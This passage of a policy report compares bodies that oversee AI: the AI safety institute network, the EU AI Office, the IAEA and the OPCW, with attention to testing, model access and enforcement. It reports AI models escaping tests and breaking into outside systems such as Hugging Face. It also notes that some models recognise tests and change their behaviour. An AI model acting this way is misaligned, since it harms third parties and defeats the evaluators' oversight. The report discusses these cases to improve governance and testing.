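| Japan | Helped to lead; ran its own tests in Japanese | Translated and marked; no model runs on record |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking puzzles |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; marked French | Supplied tasks; ran its own variation |
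| South Korea | Marked Korean | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the work | Ran hacking puzzles |
| Canada | Translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and marked Farsi |
| Kenya | Marked Kiswahili | Wrote ten tasks; marked Kiswahili |
| United States | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Took no part |

The leading institutes bring tools as well as people. Singapore has a tool called Moonshot, and UK AISI built the statistical software that the testers used to analyse the hacking puzzles. The US center wrote the version of the harder puzzle set that the others ran, though it did not take part in the exercise. Australia gets much of its expertise from other organisations. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names CSIRO's Data61, a university institute and three other groups as sources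 of technical help. Adan and colleagues estimate that 14 Australians, 12 people from Singapore and 11 from UK AISI signed the report on agents, compared with four Kenyans.

Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but no public record shows that it has its own computing power. In the third exercise, its staff wrote tasks, which Singapore ran, and studied the records of the hacking tests. Kenya's was one of four institutes that contributed something new to the exercise's design without leading any part of it, and the only one of the four that ran no models.

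Kenya can add a local fraud to the test, but it can't decide alone what counts as harm or repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, and that African institutes get dedicated computing power and funding for several years.

They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and they don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either. There is also a decent argument for letting one institute run everything, because results are easier to compare when the software and settings are the same. But the cybersecurity tests show that this isn't essential, since three institutes in different parts of the world ran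 the same baseline and then divided the variations among themselves. Kenya could do the same if someone lent it the computing power, and its staff would learn to run models, which annotation doesn't teach.

### Access by consent

Most of the models in these exercises were open-weight, so the testers didn't need the developers' permission. Governments worry more about the newest closed models, and institutes depend on the developers for access to those. The EU AI Office has some legal power to demand access, but the British and American institutes rely on developers' agreement.

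An agreement with a developer can give an institute deep access to a model. In a cybersecurity test that UK AISI described in August 2026, its staff ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on the company's general-release models. An ordinary customer could not have run the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The episode shows that an institute with this kind of access needs staff who can contain what they are testing.

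The developer still sets the terms of access. The clearest recent evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator outside the network. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their makers did not intend. They worked from Anthropic's internal report, which contains examples that the company withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

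Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but did neither. For a second review, published two weeks later, METR had a private version of the risk report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This time METR had the right to say whether the company had removed anything that mattered to its findings, a useful protection because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

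Other developers have also given outside evaluators access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot in which METR studied the risks of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI run internally. So voluntary access can produce serious findings, including unwelcome ones. But a company can offer less access next time, and an institute without legal powers can only object publicly.

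### The "trusted partners" talks

An institute outside the United States may need the US government's consent as well as the developer's to test an American model. Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because the US government had ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

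According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, representatives of several countries suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening of the summit that a limited number of "trusted partners" get access to the American models despite the ban. Three diplomats described the idea to Reuters. News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France expected progress within weeks.

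The diplomats were talking about access to use the models, which is separate from access to test them. A bank that may run Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software doesn't automatically get to examine the model with its safeguards off. If the partners were only the G7 countries and the EU, the scheme would also leave out four members of the testing network: Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Singapore has led part of every exercise so far.

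While the two models were switched off, an alliance with the United States did not guarantee a government access to them. This complicates any plan to base shared testing on alliances alone.

### A network without China

China, which produces more notable models than any country except the United States, isn't a member. India and all of Latin America are also absent, and Kenya is the only African member. These gaps affect the work. The third exercise covered Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute, and those were among the languages in which the judge models were least reliable. Critics can fairly say that ten institutes, mostly from rich countries, have no standing to decide for everyone what a safe model is.

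Supporters of a small network can answer that testing requires trust. Evaluators handle working jailbreaks and data on dangerous weapons, which Canada's institute wants to keep out of public reports. They will share this material only with people they trust to protect it. Developers are also more likely to give access to a new model to a few known testers than to a large group. Joint tests also go faster when every participant already knows how to run a model and interpret the results.

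The answer is good for secret material but much weaker for what the network has published so far. The joint exercises relied largely on public benchmarks and open-weight models, and were meant more to improve methods than to expose any one model. A Chinese or Indian institute could have joined the ten-language test without seeing anything sensitive, and Indian markers might have caught errors in Telugu that others missed. The argument from similar capacity is weaker still. The members' capacities already differ widely, and people learn testing mainly by doing it, so a country that must be good at it before joining will find it hard to gain the skill.

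The members could therefore work in two groups. Any competent public institute, including China's, could join exercises on testing methods, while results on unreleased models would go only to institutes that the developer and its government accept. The group sharing results would remain small and operate mostly on American terms. The open group would give more countries a say in how everyone tests, which will matter a good deal if governments take up one of the 2026 proposals to build global oversight on such a network.

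## The European AI Office: a regulator that hires its own experts

The European AI Office can demand access to a closed model, while most members of the testing network need the developer's agreement. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in 27 countries. A company may respond to a demand with extensive results from its own tests, and the Office then has to judge whether those tests were any good. It therefore needs people who could have run the tests themselves, and it has to hire them on EU pay scales.

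### What the Office can demand

The Commission set up the Office through a January 2024 decision, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) adds that developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the main ones: models could escape human control, help with cyberattacks, manipulate people or undermine their basic rights, or contribute to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear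 incident.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can require documents. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software connection or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can impose remedies ranging from ordering a company to reduce a risk to taking the model off the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation.

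In guidance for companies, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks fail. If a company offers during these talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. Developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Asking less of signatories is a sensible way for a small regulator to save effort, provided that they do follow better practices than other companies.

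### The first four months of enforcement

The Office gained its powers just after a series of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July.

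The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

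By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Requesting information is the mildest of the Office's powers, but an institute that relies on consent would have had only the voluntary documents.

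Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Exempting them would leave a serious gap, since developers learn a good deal about loss of control from their own tests. The Office's questions suggest a way to narrow this gap, because they cover the companies' risk assessments and security practices, which the Act does regulate for models on the market. An escape during a test could be evidence that those practices are poor, even if the test itself is exempt. It isn't clear that a court would accept this argument.

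### Hiring on EU pay scales

In May 2024 the Commission said that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reports more than 100 staff a year after the launch, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports more than 125 in autumn 2025. In July 2026 a Commission official said the Office had 145, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

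Only half of these people work in the two units closest to enforcement, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other four units deal with subjects such as robotics, health and innovation, because the Office also has to promote AI in Europe.

The safety unit has most of the specialists in testing and risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit therefore has somewhere between 20 and 40 technically trained people. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no AI law to enforce, had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

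Transformer gives several reasons for the difference. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. EU pay scales are rigid, whereas the British institute can pay above normal civil-service rates. The British institute began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. The Office takes months to hire someone, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. It can hire only EU citizens, while the British institute accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

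Senior posts have been slow to fill too. The lead scientific adviser helps direct the testing of models. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

Several people have proposed a larger Office. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Office planned to recruit 53 more people. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38, subject to the 2027 budget. If all 38 joined the safety and compliance units, the two units would have 110 people. Chloé Touzet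 of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and it has little choice with so few staff.

The Office can also use outside experts, because the Act lets the Commission appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could help if a problem suddenly arose in a field such as virology. But Christoph warns that the pool of independent people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. The Office also still needs staff to decide what to test and to judge the contractor's work.

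### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel, separate from the UN's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 members through an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country should have one to three members, as should Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which share the EU's single market. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

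The Commission filled all 60 places on the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its list of members includes 11 from outside those countries, among them two Americans, two Canadians and a Chinese national. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. The panel therefore gives the Office a partial way round the citizenship rule that limits its hiring.

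Its conflict rules are much stricter than the UN panel's. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The main uncertainty is how the rules apply to experts whose employers test models for developers. The contract rule covers the expert's own contracts, so the Commission has to judge from the declaration whether an employer's contract matters.

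The panel is less independent of the Office itself. The Office and the Commission's research service provide its secretariat, and the Commission decides which members work on which task, after consulting the chair. Abate, the Office's scientific adviser, is also listed as a panel member. This arrangement is convenient for getting advice, but the panel is also meant to warn the Office about risks it may have missed.

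### How an expert's concern becomes a demand

A formal warning from the panel is called a qualified alert. Suppose a member reads new research and comes to suspect that a model on sale in the EU can break into hospital computers with little human help. The regulation and the powers that Christoph describes would allow the following steps:

1. The member persuades colleagues to prepare an alert, which the panel can do at any time without being asked. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts, the chair can have the secretariat organise one.
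2. The panel may need the company's own documents. The member leading the work can ask the Office to obtain them if a third of the panel, 20 people, agrees. The Office decides within two weeks of a complete request and lets only the lead member and two colleagues see the material.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert, with its reasons, through a secure channel.
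5. The Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks then start only when it has received it.
6. The Office either closes the alert or acts on it. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the case.
7. The Commission demands documents from the company. If they don't settle the matter, it can order an evaluation with access to the model, and then require safeguards or a withdrawal.

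Two weeks is very fast for a public body. The process is weaker at its start and end. Members are paid only for tasks the Office requests, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. Getting 31 busy people to vote on a specialised claim could also be slow, although the panel may adopt a procedure that counts silence as agreement.

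The panel's alerts were supposed to matter most in the year before the Office had its powers. MLex reported in August 2025 that the Commission was relying on them to investigate possible violations during that year. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until two months before the year ended, so no one could issue alerts for the first ten months.

The panel has since influenced enforcement by a simpler route. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about loss of control. Its members then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains. This route needs no vote of 31 members, and it lets the Office use their knowledge when deciding what to ask. But it works only for cases the Office has already chosen to pursue, so the alert is still useful for raising others.

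### Who enforces what inside the EU

The Office shares enforcement with authorities in each member state. The table uses illustrative examples to show how they divide this work for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build on them.

| What the rules cover | Who enforces them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | The model behind a chatbot |
| Systems from the company that made the model | AI Office | That company's own chatbot |
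| Systems built into very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office | An AI assistant in a large social network |
| Most other systems | National authorities | A small firm's customer-service bot, built on another company's model |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | A translation tool in an EU agency |

This is more centralised than the original plan. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the Office sole charge of systems whose maker also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Christoph compares centralised enforcement favourably with that of the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce with uneven speed and resources. But the change also gives more work to an Office that is already short of staff.

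National authorities can ask the Office for help from the panel's experts. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary, and it must keep access fair between countries. This could help small states a good deal, but it depends on every state having an authority ready to ask. When enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities and fund them properly.

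The AI Board has a representative from each member state and coordinates the national authorities. It met for the tenth time in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). After a qualified alert, the Office must inform the Board before acting but doesn't need its approval, so no state has a veto like the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

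Some responsibilities also overlap within the Commission. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms that another team enforces. In an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface thinks that the platform law should deal with risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and children, and the AI Act with how OpenAI builds the model. Neither law can replace the other, so Böswald wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. Separate international organisations will probably find such coordination harder than two teams in one institution.

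### What a body of sovereign states could copy

A new international body could adopt much of the panel's rulebook without any special legal power. Its founding states could simply decide to require published declarations of interest, exclude company employees, keep a reserve list of experts and set a two-week deadline for answering warnings. The national quotas would need changing, because a panel of 60 has room for someone from each of 30 countries but not from each of the UN's 193 members.

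The power to make demands is much harder to copy, because it rests on EU law. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so no national parliament has to approve a request to OpenAI. The Commission can fine a company itself, and EU courts can settle disputes over whether the fine was lawful. The Commission's staff and experts also have legal duties of confidentiality, which make it easier to ask a company for trade secrets. An ordinary international organisation would have to ask each government to act on its behalf, including the developer's home government.

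The EU's strongest source of leverage over AI developers is its market. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to EU rules because they sell in the EU. States outside the EU could do the same by agreeing to ban the sale of any model whose developer had refused an inspection. Each state would need its own law to enforce the ban, and the strength of the threat would depend on the size of their combined market.

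Even the EU's leverage over AI companies has limits. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". The US government could also forbid a company to show a model to foreigners, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Commission could then keep the model out of Europe, but its experts couldn't test it.

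## The International Atomic Energy Agency: how inspectors get their expertise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants in countries that distrust one another, even though it can't fine anyone or shut a company out of a market. People who want an international inspectorate for AI cite it as their model more often than any other body.

The agency opened in Vienna in 1957. It is best known for "safeguards", its checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares what it has, and the agency counts, seals and films the material and takes samples. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them had also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider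 access.

### Staff, money and training

Trevor Findlay, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), writes that the IAEA has about 2,560 staff from more than 100 countries. Only about 200 are inspectors. The agency reports that it made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* sets an operating regular budget of €436.1 million, 57% of the agency's total budget. In May 2026 the EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of what the agency had billed them.

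The agency trains new inspectors itself, in a six-month course of ten modules. Eleven people finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven had started that March. The agency can't teach everything in Vienna, because trainees need to practise in a working nuclear plant. It held 34 of its 78 staff courses elsewhere, mainly at plants that member states opened for the purpose. An AI inspectorate would similarly need developers or national institutes to let trainees work on a real frontier model. Six months would also be a long time for a course in AI, because at the rate the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would roughly double in that time.

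Most professional staff have fixed-term contracts and normally leave within seven years, although the agency keeps some specialists longer. Turnover brings in people who have recently worked in the industry and sends experienced inspectors home to national regulators. The agency also loses people it has spent money training. For AI, seven years would probably be too long for a tester who had no chance to return to a laboratory during that time.

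The agency also trains people from countries with little nuclear industry. Since 1983 it has taken 191 trainees from 75 states, only about five a year, most recently for nine months each. The 2024 group included people from Togo, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Trainees learn safeguards work by doing it, while Kenya's AI institute has had little chance to learn that way with running models.

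### What member states lend

By the IAEA's count, 23 states and the European Commission were carrying out 281 support tasks for its safeguards work. They provided research, equipment, materials and access to plants. Germany supplied software for a new handheld radiation detector, Sweden and Finland helped to test a robot that checks spent fuel under water, and the United States gave the agency a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants.

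This help could give the lenders influence over the inspectors. To limit that risk, the agency tests and authorises instruments before its inspectors rely on them, and keeps its own stock of about 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million. It also draws on rival lenders, including the United States, China and Russia. Its independence is still incomplete, because the United States pays up to a quarter of the regular budget and adds voluntary contributions.

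### One cotton swipe, from the plant to a finding

Every nuclear process lets a little material escape, however tightly the operators seal it. If a government says that a plant enriches uranium only to the low level that power stations need, dust in the building can show inspectors whether someone has enriched it further. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes how the agency examines this dust.

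The inspectors first swipe their own clothing so that analysts can later rule out particles the inspectors brought with them. One inspector then wipes surfaces with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square, while the other handles the clean equipment. The cloths go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there screen each cloth for radioactivity and replace its label with a code, which is all that the laboratories doing the detailed analysis see.

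Analysts at the agency pick at least two laboratories and tell each what to measure. One method dissolves the whole cloth and measures the total uranium and plutonium on it, which takes three to four weeks. The other examines single particles and usually takes a few days. It can find a few grains of highly enriched uranium among millions of harmless ones, which might not be noticeable in an average.

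The laboratories upload their results to a secure database, and the agency's analysts compare them with the state's declaration. If the two don't match, the agency asks the state for an explanation. The particles alone can't show whether the declaration is wrong, since they may have arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA (2025) reported man-made uranium particles at three places in Iran that the government had not declared. The agency spent years seeking a credible explanation, much longer than the laboratory analysis took.

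The agency relies on outside laboratories because its own has capacity for at most a fifth of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. In 2021 the agency collected more than 470 of these samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them. The whole network, which also covers larger samples of nuclear material, now has 26 laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission.

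Most of these laboratories belong to governments with a stake in the results. A Russian or American chemist might want to protect an ally or embarrass an enemy, but the code makes it hard to know which country a sample came from. If one laboratory makes a mistake or cheats, the other laboratory's result should expose it. The agency also runs regular comparison exercises to check the laboratories' accuracy. These safeguards let it use national expertise without having to trust any one country. The choice of laboratories matters too, because the protection is weaker if both belong to close allies.

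### How the chemical weapons inspectors test their laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, requires national laboratories to pass tests before it relies on them. It sends them samples containing unnamed chemicals, which they have 15 days to identify. To become and remain a "designated laboratory", a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its three latest tests. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the round. When the OPCW sends real samples away for analysis, the Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine them.

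The OPCW adds control samples to the real ones, and in 2018 these caused a public dispute. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical related to BZ to check the quality of the work. The control had worked as intended, but without that context the leaked result looked like evidence of a cover-up. Anyone who copies the method should publish the rules for controls before the first politically sensitive case.

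### Testing AI models blind

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a blind test of one model by several institutes. A coordinator would give the model a code name and send it to at least two institutes with the same instructions. It would also send control models, for example one that researchers had trained to misbehave on a certain cue and one with no planted fault. The institutes would report separately, and the coordinator would grade them on whether they found the planted fault and whether they reported faults that weren't there.

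The network of AI institutes already tried duplication in its 2025 hacking tests. Hiding the model and grading the testers would be harder.

| Protection | For nuclear dust | For an AI model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Inspectors take the swipe themselves | A tester copies the model or connects to it | A right to take the version that the company actually uses |
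| Anonymity | A code replaces the label | A code name replaces the model's name | A way to hide its writing style and other signs of its maker |
| Duplication | At least two laboratories measure the sample | At least two institutes run the tests | Agreement on how much their scores may differ |
| Tested laboratories | Laboratories measure material of known composition | Institutes look for planted faults | Control models that resemble real dangers |

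The lack of independent sampling is the most serious gap. Inspectors collect dust samples themselves, so they know where the dust came from, whereas an institute testing a closed model usually has to get access from the developer. The developer runs the connection and may be able to monitor it. The tested version could differ from the one in use, and nobody outside the company would know.

Another problem, which no laboratory procedure removes, is that some AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour, whereas a uranium particle has the same composition whoever examines it. Two institutes could test a model, get the same reassuring result and both be wrong, because duplication does not catch errors that all the laboratories share.

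Grading the institutes would still be worthwhile, and it could start soon because it needs only open-weight models and a coordinator who keeps the planted faults secret. It would give a government outside the network a better reason to believe a result than the reputation of the institute that produced it.

### When a state refuses entry

The agency's expertise is of little use at a site its inspectors can't enter. American and Israeli forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February, when a second round of strikes began. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September.

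Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency should normally verify such material every month but has been unable to since the bombing. It also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

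States can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA's board has demanded that Iran reverse its decision to bar several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2025). A body can spend years training specialists whom a government then refuses to accept.

Iran says talks on inspections can't continue while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It also worries about confidentiality, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Whatever Iran's other motives, a government under threat has reason to fear that an inspector's report will help someone choose targets. The same fear could arise over data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that rival powers deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. The Iranian case suggests that such threats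 would make inspections harder to secure.

The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Five states can veto action by the Council, although no member has a veto on the board. The agency has at least been open about what it doesn't know where its rights are too weak. Thirteen states still have an old type of agreement that suspends its right to inspect, and it no longer draws any conclusion about them. An AI body could easily adopt the same rule and publish "no conclusion" when a developer or state withheld access, rather than imply that all was well.

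### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which examined 43 works, defends comparing AI with nuclear technology, although many writers think the two differ too much for the comparison to help. Its central finding is that much of the comparison's value doesn't depend on the two technologies being similar. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between great powers, failed nuclear plans serve as warnings, and the boldness of some early proposals makes it easier to discuss ambitious ideas for AI.

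This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy the agency. An "IAEA for AI" would need at least some of the conditions that allowed the original to work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists the agency as one precedent for a body that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and predicts that such a body would struggle to persuade states to join and to keep up with changing risks.

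Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce physical materials that nobody can copy. People can copy software, so defenders of the comparison between nuclear and AI inspection look to chips instead. Baker argues that checks on AI could become about as manageable as past nuclear checks if they focus on hardware and if governments prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but point out that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. A trained model can also spread once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make it work, which has no direct parallel in nuclear material.

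Even an accurate count would lose value over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1957, but a limit on computing power would have to be lowered repeatedly to keep covering models of the same ability.

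The agency changes its technical methods slowly. It began revising how it plans inspections for certain states in 2019 and finalised the procedure in 2024, though its planners call a state's route to weapons material "near term" only if it would take two years or less. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski) records that swipe sampling began in January 1996, five years after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Delays this long would make an AI inspectorate ineffective. It would need authority to change its tests without reopening the treaty, and probably without waiting for the next meeting of its board.

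In the 1950s governments ran almost all of the small nuclear industry, so the agency dealt with diplomats and kept companies at a distance. Findlay, in the Microsoft volume, calls this a flaw. Private uranium-mining companies still influenced the rules by pressing governments to exempt natural uranium from safeguards. For AI, Findlay advises bringing companies in from the start. One possible model is the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments. Companies would be useful on technical committees, but letting them vote on whether a developer had broken the rules would repeat the conflict of interest that already affects AI standards.

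Governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, but that agreement achieved less than critics of the comparison suggest. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and inspections became compulsory for states without nuclear weapons only when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. If they are right, a frightening AI accident would not be enough to create an inspectorate unless the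 leading powers also saw an advantage in one.

The great powers wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, American and Soviet officials discussed it in secret, and the United States funded it generously. No such partnership exists for AI. The United States voted against appointing even a UN panel of scientists, and China has set up its own organisation.

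The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the checks they choose. This made sense when the aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But under the same terms, an AI agency would inspect almost everyone except the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the frontier models. The treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are a closer precedent. Hickey, another author in the review, studied one of them, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and drew the lesson that AI inspectors need a technical way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

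## The UN and the OECD: joining up existing bodies

Governments built a separate agency for nuclear material, but for AI they have so far mostly tried to get existing organisations to work together. At the UN, several agencies jointly run a new forum. The OECD has merged with one related body and runs a reporting system for another. Both approaches cost little but leave some of the old rivalries in place.

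### A forum without its own staff

The UN forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Paragraph 4 of the General Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel describes it as a place for governments, companies, researchers and civil society to discuss cooperation on AI. The resolution lists seven topics, from safe systems to open-source software. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year alongside an already scheduled UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

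The Assembly did not set up an office to run the Dialogue or the panel. In paragraph 10, it asks the Secretary-General to find support for them "within existing resources and mandates". This support is to come from across the UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI. In practice, "existing resources" means that agencies get no new money for the task and have to take staff from other work.

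Paragraph 11 encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, for example by paying the travel costs of people from developing countries. Its only condition is that the contributions are public. The recent trouble over the panel's links to donors suggests that this is a weak safeguard.

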